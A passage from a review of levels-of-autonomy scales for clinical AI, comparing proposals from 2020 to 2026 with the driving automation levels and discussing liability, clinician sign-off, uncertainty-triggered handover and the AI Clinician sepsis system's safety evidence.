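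For assistive AI, Verdicchio and Perin would replace the Comment's rule with a "principle of confidence", under which people working together may assume that the others are doing their part, as drivers do at a junction. In their example, a doctor misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to indicate it. The doctor is liable under the Comment's rule. Under the principle of confidence, the doctor could normally rely on the system, and would have a duty to contradict it only when there were clear signs of trouble, such as serious doubts about its reliability or use outside its authorised purpose.

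They admit that AI may not yet be reliable enough in some uses to justify such confidence, and that a doctor may have to check the system's conclusion to notice any sign that it is wrong. The second problem seems more serious, because a doctor who never checks would rarely have a reason to doubt the system. But under the Comment's rule, doctors would be liable for every error of an assistive tool, including errors they could not reasonably have seen, so they would be inclined to redo all its work, and it would save them little time.

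### How far the argument goes

In their short Comment, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak show well that two categories are too few, since one contrasting pair of products within the same category is enough to show this. Their claim that the levels track risk needs more support. They did not test whether clinicians or regulators would classify the same products the same way, and they offered no data on whether errors become more common or more harmful from one level to the next. The disagreement over IDx-DR suggests that people would find it hard to agree on a product's level from the names alone.

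The levels also may not measure risk, because the three determinants leave out how much harm a wrong answer can do. Two systems with the same backup and equally narrow domains would have the same level, even if one could delay an eye appointment and the other could miss a brain haemorrhage. Wellnhofer reports that two American radiology organisations raised a related point with the FDA. They did not accept IDx-DR as a good model for autonomous AI in radiology, because it only refers patients to a specialist, while a wrong output in radiology could be much more dangerous.

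Verdicchio and Perin criticise the idea of autonomy itself, arguing that medical AI always depends on the people who built it. In one method for finding brain malformations, doctors' expertise determines which measurements count as healthy. Deep learning systems also depend on people to label the training images and decide what error rate is acceptable. This is a good reason not to treat a Level 4 system as a moral agent or excuse its makers from responsibility. It is a weaker objection to the scale, which describes who monitors and decides while a patient is being treated. A driverless car also depends on its programmers, but J3016 can still classify it as a car that nobody on board has to drive.

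They reject full automation in medicine for other reasons. They argue that attackers can manipulate these systems, and that patients have a right to an explanation, which a doctor cannot give without understanding how the AI reached its answer. They do not object on grounds of accuracy, because they accept that some systems may already match professionals. The Comment's objection to Level 5 could weaken as trials accumulate, but a long record of good results would not by itself give patients an explanation of their diagnosis.

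Wellnhofer repeats the proposal's three determinants and its call for supervised pilots, and Festor and colleagues drew on the levels in their 2021 scale for AI that recommends or gives treatment. *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on diagnostic AI, cites the Comment when it distinguishes assistive tools, which involve a human "to some degree", from autonomous ones. It then concentrates on assistive tools, a group that covers human involvement ranging from reading each scan to glancing at a list of alerts.

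The two categories were still in use in 2023, when *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* contrasted a tool that shows a radiologist the probability of an abnormality with one that identifies normal X-rays and reports them without a radiologist. The second tool is autonomous for the X-rays it classifies as normal, but a radiologist may still have to read all the others, and a hospital cannot tell from the word "autonomous" how many that will be.

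## The 2021 scale for AI that recommends or gives treatment

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scale with treatment in mind. It cites the 2020 proposal by Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, which did not distinguish between AI that interprets a scan and AI that chooses a treatment. The 2021 paper focuses mainly on which safety requirements a system should meet as its autonomy rises. Its six authors, doctors and engineers from Imperial College London and the University of York, presented it at a workshop of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety.

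The medical example for the 2021 scale is an AI that doses drugs. The table's last column gives the nearest level in J3016 and is not part of the scale.

| Level | Driving illustration | Drug-dosing illustration | Who decides and bears responsibility | Nearest J3016 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver without assistance | Standard care | Human | 0 |
| 1 | Satellite navigation suggests a direction | Clinicians can see the AI's recommendation | Human | 0 |
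| 2 | The car follows its lane on a motorway while the driver keeps hands on the wheel | The AI changes doses while doctors continually check | Human | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | The car drives and asks the person behind the wheel for help when it cannot cope | The AI changes doses and can alert clinicians when it is highly uncertain | AI | 3 |
| 4 | A self-driving car with no driving cockpit | The AI changes doses with no human backup | AI | 4 or 5 |

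Level 0 is standard care, the baseline against which a hospital would judge an AI's performance and safety. At Level 1, clinicians choose whether to look at the AI's output. Festor and colleagues demand little of the software at this level because the team should be able to work without it, as a driver can follow road signs when the navigation fails. They expect a fault to have minimal impact on decisions, which may be optimistic. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 228 critical care physicians. A single recommended treatment drew the physicians towards it, with no clear difference between good and poor advice, although many adjusted poor advice into something better.

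At Level 2 the AI acts while an expert watches continuously and can take over at any time. The level also covers a system that recommends doses for a person to give, as long as an expert keeps reviewing them. If a nurse gives each dose only after a doctor has approved it, the AI is assistive, and the doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. If a pump changes the dose by itself, the AI is autonomous, and the doctor can only override a dose that is already running.

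At Level 3, nobody has to watch the AI continuously, and safety depends on handover. At Level 4, the AI must manage every situation within its defined scope of use. Festor and colleagues thought this unrealistic in 2021 for both self-driving cars and drug dosing, and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in health care.

### Where responsibility passes to the AI

Responsibility moves from the human to the AI between Levels 2 and 3, where continuous oversight ends. It would be hard to blame a doctor for a dose she wasn't expected to monitor. But the scale treats making the final decision and bearing responsibility for it as the same thing. Software cannot compensate a patient, so the responsibility has to fall on the developer, the hospital or someone else, and the paper does not specify who. It also does not deal separately with a Level 3 case in which the AI hands over to the clinician,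 who then makes the error. The 2020 proposal would make the clinician liable.

At Level 2 the clinician is still responsible, even if the AI changes doses faster than anyone can think them through. Habli and Jia, who co-wrote the scale, later worked on this problem with Cunningham, Hughes and other researchers. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, they warn that the clinician's role could shrink to a "sense check" on the AI while the legal burden stays with the clinician.

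### Differences from the driving levels

Levels 2 and 3 roughly match J3016, but the scale differs from it at both ends. Satellite navigation is at Level 1 here, whereas J3016 does not count it as driving automation because the driver still does all the steering and braking. Adaptive cruise control, at Level 1 in J3016, would be at Level 2 of the 2021 scale because it acts on the car while the driver watches. Starting lower makes sense for medicine because so much clinical software only gives advice, and putting all of it at Level 0 would group it with care that uses no AI.

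Level 4 merges the top two driving levels, since a car without a cockpit could be at either. It therefore doesn't distinguish an AI that doses one drug on one ward from an AI that treats any patient. Festor and colleagues partly make up for this by insisting that a system's level is meaningful only for a given task and environment. They add that the risk can differ greatly between environments. For example, an AI that mows a lawn badly does far less harm than one that lets a car drift out of its lane on a motorway.

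The top level also depends on whether human backup is available, while the test in J3016 is whether the system needs it. Suppose an AI can manage every dosing problem in its scope and a doctor is on the ward. The equivalent car would be at Level 4 in J3016 because nobody has to step in. On the 2021 scale, the AI could be at Level 3 just because the doctor is there.

### Stroke alerts, sedation and ventilators

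Festor and colleagues assign Level 1 to software that detects strokes on brain scans and alerts physicians, because it only supports the physicians' decisions and improves workflow.

Festor and colleagues put closed-loop drug dosing at Level 2. During surgery, the anaesthetist might set a target concentration of anaesthetic in the brain. The system repeatedly measures the depth of sedation from the brain's electrical activity and adjusts the dose to stay on target. Other prototypes control blood pressure similarly, and one that they cite had already been tested against manual control in a randomised trial. An anaesthetist supervises throughout and can take over.

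The 2021 scale's example for Level 3 is a mechanical ventilator that adapts to the patient to speed up weaning, the gradual withdrawal of breathing support. The paper does not explain how such a ventilator detects uncertainty in its own decisions, which is the new requirement at this level. An alarm for rapid breathing would bring a clinician to the bedside, but it detects a problem with the patient rather than uncertainty in the ventilator's decision.

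The sedation example also introduces a second idea of autonomy. Festor and colleagues compare the closed-loop system to a person carrying out a clinician's order, and argue that an AI is autonomous when it is not working to a precise human specification. That test depends on who chooses the target, whereas the levels depend on who is watching. An AI that chose its own blood pressure target under constant supervision would be at Level 2. An AI that held a doctor's target overnight, and called for help when unsure, would be at Level 3, although choosing the target is the harder decision. J3016 avoids this conflict because the traveller picks the destination at every level.

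### Recognising when to ask for help

A Level 3 system must recognise states in which its output might be wrong and ask for human input. People may respond more slowly than at Level 2 because they are no longer watching, so the delay has to be acceptable for the task. For example, an on-call doctor could be adequate backup for weaning a patient off breathing support, which can probably wait an hour, but not for giving drugs that raise blood pressure, because a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing cannot wait that long. Festor and colleagues do not specify acceptable delays or what the AI should do with the dose while it waits.

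*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) tries out a way to measure two kinds of uncertainty separately. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as when two patients with identical records respond differently to the same dose. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance because it has seen few similar patients. Clinicians should watch the patient closely when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and give the recommendation little weight when epistemic uncertainty is high. Epistemic uncertainty seems the better trigger for a handover, since a doctor cannot remove chance but may know something the model never learned.

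The model predicts a distribution of outcomes for each dose, divided into quantiles, under each of many plausible settings of its parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the predictions across those settings, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance across the quantiles after averaging the predictions over the settings.

The researchers first tested this on simple simulated grids. In one, they withheld most examples of moves out of the central square, and the model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was correctly high there. In another, wind pushed the agent towards a cliff 20% of the time, and aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind affected the outcome most. They then used intensive care records, where epistemic uncertainty was mostly low for common patient states and high only for rarer ones.

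The method can therefore pick out unfamiliar patients, but the researchers did not test whether its uncertain recommendations were worse. An AI can also be wrong about a patient who seems familiar. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that hospitals cannot record electronically. An AI might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient is already swollen with excess fluid. Its uncertainty could be low because the records look ordinary, and at Level 3 there might be no clinician at the bedside to notice.

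### The AI Clinician

The drug-dosing example comes from the authors' own research. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Faisal and others published in 2018, recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors support these patients' circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels.

The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 patient states, and suggests a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. Here the reward was positive if the patient was alive 90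 days after admission and negative if the patient died. The aim was to learn which of the doctors' decisions led to survival, rather than simply to copy them.

The 2018 results were favourable but retrospective. The Becker's Hospital Review article *‘AI Clinician’ outperforms physicians in treating sepsis patients* reported that the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its suggestions. This does not show that those doses lowered mortality, because doctors may have chosen such doses for patients who were more likely to survive anyway.

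### Why safety evidence is harder to get

A developer can test a classifier that recognises skin tumours by comparing its answers with known diagnoses. Festor and colleagues explain that sepsis treatment has no such gold standard. Doctors traditionally gave fluids first, aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and added vasopressors if shock persisted. By 2020 it was becoming clear that a single pressure target was not appropriate, as Habli and colleagues explained in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The goals of treatment can also conflict, since large volumes of fluid may temporarily help the heart's output but raise the risk of kidney failure later.

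Disagreement with doctors is also hard to interpret, because the AI is supposed to improve on what they do. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later study by the same group, calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An unusual recommendation may be harmful or better than usual care, and clinicians may get no explanation to help them tell which.

Developers cannot let the AI experiment on patients. A program learning an Atari game can lose any number of times, and everything relevant is on the screen. No simulator of the human body is realistic enough for the AI to practice that way, and hospital records capture only part of a patient's condition.

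Any effect a dose has is hard to isolate. Blood pressure may respond at once, the kidneys may take hours or days, and death or recovery may come weeks later, after many other decisions. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that sicker patients also receive different treatment, for reasons the records only partly capture. A high dose could look deadly just because doctors reserve it for patients who are already dying.

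Researchers therefore use past records to estimate how patients would have fared under the AI. One common method gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the AI would have done. If the AI often departs from usual practice, few patients contribute much to the estimate. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative used in intensive care, had 2,531 patients in its main group but an effective sample size of three.

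*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that models trained on data cut into regular intervals can adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. Standard retrospective tests miss this weakness if researchers have cut the test data into the same intervals. Averages can also hide weaknesses. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested a different sepsis model on 6,928 past patients, it appeared to beat the doctors overall but lost that advantage in several groups of complex cases.

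Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in health care, describes an assessment of whether the AI Clinician could move from intensive care to emergency departments. Late diagnosis of sepsis and wide variation in treatment limited the system's usefulness in emergency departments.

### The safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Festor and colleagues expected the safety case for the AI Clinician to vary with its intended level. At Level 1, it could rely on doctors rejecting a dangerous dose, but at Level 3 it would have to show that the AI avoids such doses or asks for help in time. Zhao wants more evidence when an action is more immediate and harder to reverse. Both considerations seem necessary, since closed-loop systems that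 give a sedative and a moisturiser could be at the same level despite their different risks.

The group published part of its safety work in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The study followed AMLAS, a method for tracing each hazard in the clinic to a requirement that the AI must meet. Clinical experts helped define four hazardous choices, and the team then counted how often doctors had made each one when the patient's condition made it possible.

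| Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made these choices less often than doctors, although for the third hazard the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. Across all 984,269 data points, doctors made one of the four choices 2.2% of the time, compared with about 2.0% for the original AI and 1.9% for the retrained one. The AI's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for doctors, but some fall was to be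 expected because the new scoring included the penalties.

An AI that makes a choice less often than doctors do is safer only if that choice is a mistake. When doctors leave low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, some of them probably have good reasons. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They acknowledge that the records probably include some patients near the end of life, and others with brain haemorrhages whose blood pressure doctors had raised on purpose. They did not assess whether patients fared worse after the choices they had labelled unsafe.

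The penalty also discourages hazardous doses without forbidding them, and the retrained AI still recommended 18,929 of them. Zhao advises against relying only on large penalties for choices that medicine rules out, because a larger reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A separate rule that blocks the dose would be more reliable at Level 3, where a doctor may not see it in time. But the block would also stop the deliberate exceptions, so it would need a way to refer those patients to a doctor.

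Festor and colleagues called their approach necessary but not sufficient. They had not tested the system in the field, and they described the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant for use as it stood. They also did not test whether the AI could recognise its own doubtful recommendations, so the study provides no direct evidence for the main requirement of Level 3.

### Hospital studies and the present state

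Imperial planned to bring the system into use with patients in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The system would first run in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from the doctors on duty, so the patients' care would still be at Level 0 of the 2021 scale. DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of the study's registry entry, gives an expected enrolment of 15 patients and a planned end date of August 2024.

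A follow-on study, XP2, would bring the system to Level 1. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the system would run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. Senior doctors would judge whether each suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would change their own prescription because of it. The study aimed to test whether the system could work in a busy unit, before a large randomised trial of patient outcomes.

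The registry entries don't show how far either study has progressed. Imperial last updated the XP1 entry in October 2023, and it now lists the study's status as "unknown". XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but *AI Clinician XP2*, another copy of its entry, also lists the status as unknown and shows no update after February of that year. The group has continued to study how doctors respond to the system, including in a pilot that Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), found that the wider evidence was mostly retrospective. It concluded that decision support was appropriate at this stage, but that any unsupervised use would need stronger evidence first.

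XP2 included one question about higher levels. Doctors would say whether they would intervene if the AI's dose were about to go to the patient automatically. Their answers could show how often a Level 2 system would need an override. To learn whether the AI was ready for Level 3, the researchers would also have to check whether it had flagged as uncertain the doses on which doctors would intervene.

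## Scales for medical language models and agents in 2025 and 2026

The AI Clinician only suggests doses of two treatments based on a patient's measurements, whereas a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to generate more, can be used for many tasks. The same model can be used to explain to a patient what an MRI scan is, list the medicines in a discharge note, advise a doctor on whether a particular patient needs a scan, and draft the order for it. To draft the order, the model has to work as an agent, planning several steps and calling tools such as the search function of a hospital's record system.

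A single level for the whole product would therefore give a hospital little information. The recent scales mostly rank uses of a model, and the highest-ranked uses are those in which the model acts on the patient's record or care.

### From explaining to drafting orders

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) sorted uses of medical language models into four levels of autonomy in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*. They were surveying the tests developers run on these models, and they worried that high exam scores did not show whether a model was safe in a clinic. They wanted the evidence for a model to match what it is allowed to do.

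| Level | What the model may do | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inform | Explain medicine in general, without personal advice | What is an MRI? | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| 1, transform and aggregate | Extract, summarise and retrieve information | List the medicines in a discharge note | Correct extraction, coverage, agreement with sources |
| 2, decision support | Recommend, without acting | Is an MRI appropriate for this patient? | Consistent reasoning, calibrated confidence, unsafe advice |
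| 3, agents under supervision | Plan, call tools and queue actions | Gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for sign-off | Task success, correct tool calls, audit trail |

Ye and colleagues cite the 2021 treatment scale, which used driving illustrations, but do not claim to have based their own scale on the driving levels. They object that neither the 2021 scale nor the scales for general AI agents specify which measures belong at which level. The 2021 scale did, however, vary its safety requirements with autonomy.

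At Level 2, the model cannot call tools or change the record, so the clinician has to turn its text into orders and messages, which takes time and introduces copying errors. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason for moving to Level 3. One of their examples is Almanac Copilot, an agent that navigates patient records and places draft orders.

Level 0, the lowest level, excludes anything specific to a patient. Yet the survey's typical uses for it include simplifying lab reports, which always describe a particular patient. Patients may also read Level 0 answers with no clinician present. For example, a woman who learns that most headaches are harmless may decide not to see a doctor, although the model never advised her to stay at home.

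### Which tests belong at which level

Exam questions are mainly a test for Level 0. MedQA, for instance, takes its questions from the American medical licensing exam. Such tests are inexpensive to run and show gaps in knowledge, but a model's answers can change when someone reorders the options, and they may affirm a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Ye and colleagues suggest reporting how much performance varies across wordings of a question.

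A common measure at Level 1 is F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items the model found. Suppose a discharge note contains ten medicines, and the model lists eight, seven of them correctly. The two shares are 7/8 and 7/10, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.78. The score would be the same whether the missing medicines were vitamins or blood thinners. The survey criticizes many evaluations at this level for reporting F1 without checking whether the clinically critical fields are complete.

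At Level 2, the model's confidence matters as well as its answer, because a doctor has to decide how much weight to give the advice. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A wrong diagnosis given a probability of 90% scores 0.81, compared with 0.36 for one given 60%. The survey also calls for measuring how often the model recommends a drug the patient should not have or breaks a guideline. For testing at this level, it cites HealthBench, which grades conversations against criteria written by physicians.

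A Level 2 system should also be able to decline to answer. Ye and colleagues prefer a system that is 99% accurate on the 20% of cases it answers to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the first system makes 2 errors and hands over 800 cases, while the second makes 160 errors and hands over 200. If clinicians have the same error rate on the cases they receive from either system, the first leads to fewer errors overall as long as that rate is below about 26%. But it also gives clinicians four times as many cases to handle, which the accuracy comparison doesn't include.

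At Level 3, evaluators should judge the agent's actions, checking that it completed the task under supervision and that every order and parameter matched what the clinician intended. The agent should also record the data it read, the tools it called and the person who approved the result. Simulated clinics such as AgentClinic let an agent practise on invented patients.

The survey sometimes matches tests to levels inconsistently. Its main text links tests of clinical dialogue to Levels 0 to 2, while its appendix puts them at Levels 2 and 3. The appendix also assigns PMC-Patients, which tests whether a model can find relevant articles and similar patients, to Level 3, although the survey defines retrieving information as a Level 1 task. A developer who cited such a test as Level 3 evidence would not have shown whether the agent orders the right scan.

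### Why the scale ends with sign-off in place

Even at Level 3, the top level, a clinician must independently review each order, message or referral before it takes effect, so the system is still assistive AI. On the 2021 scale, by contrast, a Level 3 system changes doses without anyone monitoring it at the time.

The problems Ye and colleagues report at Level 3 would make it hard to go further, though they offer no single argument for stopping there. An agent can reason correctly and still fail because it sends the record system a malformed request. In recent tests, many actions failed this way, partly because hospitals' record systems differ. When several tools and services are involved, people often cannot reconstruct what went wrong from the logs.

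The clinician's review can also fail. The survey describes people relying too much on automated suggestions, a form of automation bias in which they accept output that their own check would have shown to be wrong. Others ignore alerts after seeing too many. A doctor with forty queued orders at the end of a shift could approve them all in a few minutes, and the system would still be at Level 3.

Ye and colleagues also do not expect sign-off on every action to last forever. They foresee agents carrying out low-risk steps that a hospital has approved in advance, within strict limits on access. For example, a hospital might let an agent book a yearly kidney test for everyone on a certain drug, with a doctor approving the rule instead of each booking. The agent would then be autonomous within a very narrow operating domain, and the scale has no numbered level for this.

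### Levels named after roles

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of care as an interaction between patients, providers and the "ecosystem" of records, devices and other staff around them. The model comes with the Skill-Mix, a way of specifying what an AI system is competent to do. The paper cites medical education as a source for this approach, including the practice of entrusting trainees with particular tasks once they have shown they can do them.

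The six role-based levels associated with the Skill-Mix paper run from Level 0, no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to Level 5, agent. They are not original to the paper and probably come from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues that uses the same six roles for AI in general. The Skill-Mix supplement reviews existing schemes that classify systems by how they learn, how complex their tasks are and how autonomous they are. It cites Huang's *Levels of AI agents* for the first scheme and a survey of personal agents by Li and others for the second, which leaves *Levels of AGI* as the likely reference for autonomy. The source remains uncertain because the main text cites Huang for autonomy and Morris for complexity.

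A role describes how the AI and the person work together but may not make clear who has final authority. In a British hospital, a consultant is a senior doctor who makes the final decision about a patient, while in an American one, a consultant is often a specialist who advises the doctor in charge. An AI "consultant" could therefore either decide or advise. "Expert" is also ambiguous, since a hospital may value an expert's opinion and still require someone else to sign the prescription.

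Calling a system an "agent" does not specify whether a clinician must sign off on its actions. In the Clinical World Model, an AI agent can choose an action called "Request Confirmation", which returns control to a person when the agent is unsure or lacks the authority to proceed. A hospital could require that action every time, and the system would still be an agent in the ordinary technical sense, even though it could do nothing without a clinician.

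In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels for AI agents in general, not medical ones, and name them after the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the consultant level, the agent does the work and asks the user for advice, so someone comparing "consultant" systems on both scales could easily get the division of work backwards.

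The word "approver" comes closer to describing sign-off, but it has two drawbacks for medicine. Approval isn't unique to the approver level, since a Level 1 agent also needs the user's approval for any action it suggests. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. In one of their examples, the user is a chatbot that asks a specialised medical agent for information. A hospital that adopted these levels would have to specify that the approver of a clinical decision must be a clinician.

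### Authority for each step

The Skill-Mix's own scale of "assigned authority" has three modes. In monitoring, the AI observes and gives feedback without influencing the current decision. In augmentation, its output is one of several things the human considers. In automation, it replaces the human's work on that step and people check it afterwards, so no one signs off beforehand. This lack of prior sign-off is not clear from the role names.

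Safavi-Naini and colleagues assign a mode to each step of reasoning, from taking in data to acting. In their example, a patient with an intermittent irregular heartbeat wears a monitoring patch. One agent collects the signal and picks out abnormal rhythms by itself. A second proposes how urgent the problem is, for a clinician to evaluate. Meanwhile, the system prompts the patient for information about symptoms and missed medicines. If an ambulance is needed, the system prompts the provider to confirm before sending one. A single autonomy level for this product would not show the change from automation to augmentation between the first two agents. The example doesn't specify what happens if the provider doesn't answer while the patient is getting worse.

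Chains of agents create a further problem, because a doctor may think she is using an assistant that gathers data for her to consider when another agent later in the chain has already decided on the diagnosis by itself. The paper suggests that the chain should present its output with no more authority than its most restricted part has, unless the hospital has explicitly arranged otherwise.

The remaining dimensions are whom the AI serves and the operating domain. The paper describes the domain using lists of 1,918 conditions, 7 phases of care, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 provider roles, which give about 804 million combinations. Multiplying these by the 84 ways for AI to take part gives about 67.5 billion.

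Safavi-Naini and colleagues conclude that success in one combination provides minimal evidence about another. This is a useful warning against testing an AI on a ward and then using it in patients' homes, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Results from treating pneumonia on one hospital ward are surely some evidence about a similar ward, and nobody could run billions of trials. Hospitals would need a way to judge which combinations are close enough to share evidence. Safavi-Naini and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing on real systems.

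### The 2026 scale that cites driving

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026), a survey that deals mainly with medical imaging, proposes three levels. It cites the driving automation levels as a precursor, along with levels for surgical robots and AI agents.

At Level 1, assisted autonomy, the agent answers requests or fills in a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, cooperative autonomy, it breaks a task into parts and calls tools on its own, but a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At Level 3, fully autonomous operation, it runs the whole process, from checking image quality through diagnosis and reporting to scheduling follow-up, and calls on a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully achieves Level 3.

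The clinician signs off on the agent's work at both lower levels, so the levels differ in how much the agent does before the clinician looks at it. Level 2 counts as sign-off, even though the survey describes the clinician as keeping "override authority", because the clinician approves the output before it has any effect.

ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, falls into the large gap between Levels 2 and 3. It does not fit Level 2 because nobody reviews those reports first, and it does not fit Level 3 because it does not run the full process. The survey takes the idea of rising autonomy from driving but omits the operating domain, which would have helped to place such a narrow product.

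The term "fully autonomous" also doesn't specify who provides the fallback. It could describe an agent that relies on a radiologist to answer its alerts, or one that can always make the situation safe by itself.

### Ability and permission

Zhu and colleagues tie an agent's autonomy closely to its ability. They write its readiness as a function of how many specialised agents work together, how deeply they reason and check their work, and how many tools and data sources they can reach. As all three increase, readiness is supposed to rise from assisted to cooperative to autonomous. The formula doesn't specify how to measure or combine these factors, so it can't place an actual product on the scale.

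Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In their example, a user asks an agent to research the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy. At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 3, the agent draws up the plan, does the work and asks the user for guidance. The user can pause the agent at this level but may not be able to take over directly.

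A level seems better understood as what a system is permitted to do than as what it is able to do, because a hospital can always make a capable agent wait for approval. Ability still limits which level is safe. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) combines the two ideas by making permission depend on evidence. Its framework, which borrows its vocabulary from the science of measurement, has three levels, all well short of full autonomy. A system starts with monitoring and alerts. If it proves reliable, it may then make recommendations for people to review, and after more convincing evidence it may take a limited direct part in defined tasks under continued supervision.

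Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, who list the company healthPrecision among their affiliations, also want to save reviewers' time. They propose that cheap models sort the cases, better models examine the doubtful ones, and people see only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. But at their second level, humans are supposed to review all outputs. A hospital would have to choose between sorting cases this way and reviewing everything, because the sorting lets software decide which recommendations clinicians never see.

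### A referral letter in the record

Suppose a language model writes a letter referring a general practitioner's patient to a gastroenterologist for unexplained anaemia. The table applies the definitions in three of the papers to what the model may do with the letter. The letter's wording is the same in every row.

| What the model may do with the letter | Ye and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Authority in Safavi-Naini and colleagues |
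|---|---|---|---|
| Write it in a chat window on request, for the doctor to copy | Level 2 | Level 1 | Augmentation |
| Find the results itself, save a draft in the record and queue it for the doctor's signature | Level 3 | Level 2 | Augmentation |
| Send it, with the doctor able to check later | Above the scale | Between Levels 2 and 3 | Automation |

The system's level depends on what the practice permits it to do, not on the quality of its letters. A model that cites every relevant blood test and chooses the right urgency stays in the second row of the table if its letters need a signature before they are sent. A worse model that omits the patient's weight loss belongs in the third row if the practice lets it send letters by itself. The practice should still consider the quality of the letters when deciding which permission to grant.

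Saving the draft is already an action, even before the letter is sent. A nurse who opens the record might read "possible bowel cancer" and mention it to the patient before the doctor has decided whether she agrees. Another doctor might see the letter, assume the referral is under way and not make one. If the draft then sits unsigned for two weeks, the patient could wait longer than he would have without the agent. A practice using draft-and-queue would therefore need to decide who can see unsigned letters and who gets a reminder when nobody has signed one.

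## The 2026 scale for AI prescribing in high blood pressure

The highest level of Ye and colleagues' scale still requires a doctor's signature. A newer scale, for AI that prescribes blood pressure drugs, has two levels above that point. It appears in *Clinical AI*, a February 2026 report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that assesses digital health products. The report came out of a November 2025 workshop in Washington attended by health systems, insurers, developers, investors, academics and federal agencies.

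High blood pressure, or hypertension, is a good candidate for automation because the drugs are mostly cheap and work well, and much of the treatment consists of measuring, adjusting the dose and measuring again. About 120 million American adults have the condition, but only one in four has it under control. PHTI says this is partly because the health system lacks the capacity for such continuous management.

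### What each level allows

| Level | What the AI does with readings and doses | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Provide standard care |
| 1, assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | Review the readings and decide on any dose change |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Recommends dose changes, or escalates readings that are out of range | Approve each change |
| 3, supervised autonomy | Tells patients to change their dose, following an approved algorithm | Intervene only if the patient crosses a safety threshold |
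| 4, full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions by itself | Nothing |

The scale resembles the driving levels in that the person first does the work, then approves it, then stands by, but PHTI does not present it as an adaptation of J3016. The workshop modelled the move up the levels on medical training, in which residents earn independence as they show competence. Cars come up only in remarks about how safe is safe enough, including one participant's question about what medicine's "seatbelt" requirements would be.

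Some of the level names could mislead. The report uses "assistive" only for Level 1, although Level 2 is also assistive in the ordinary sense. It uses "supervised" for Level 3, whereas on the driving scale a person has to supervise at Level 2.

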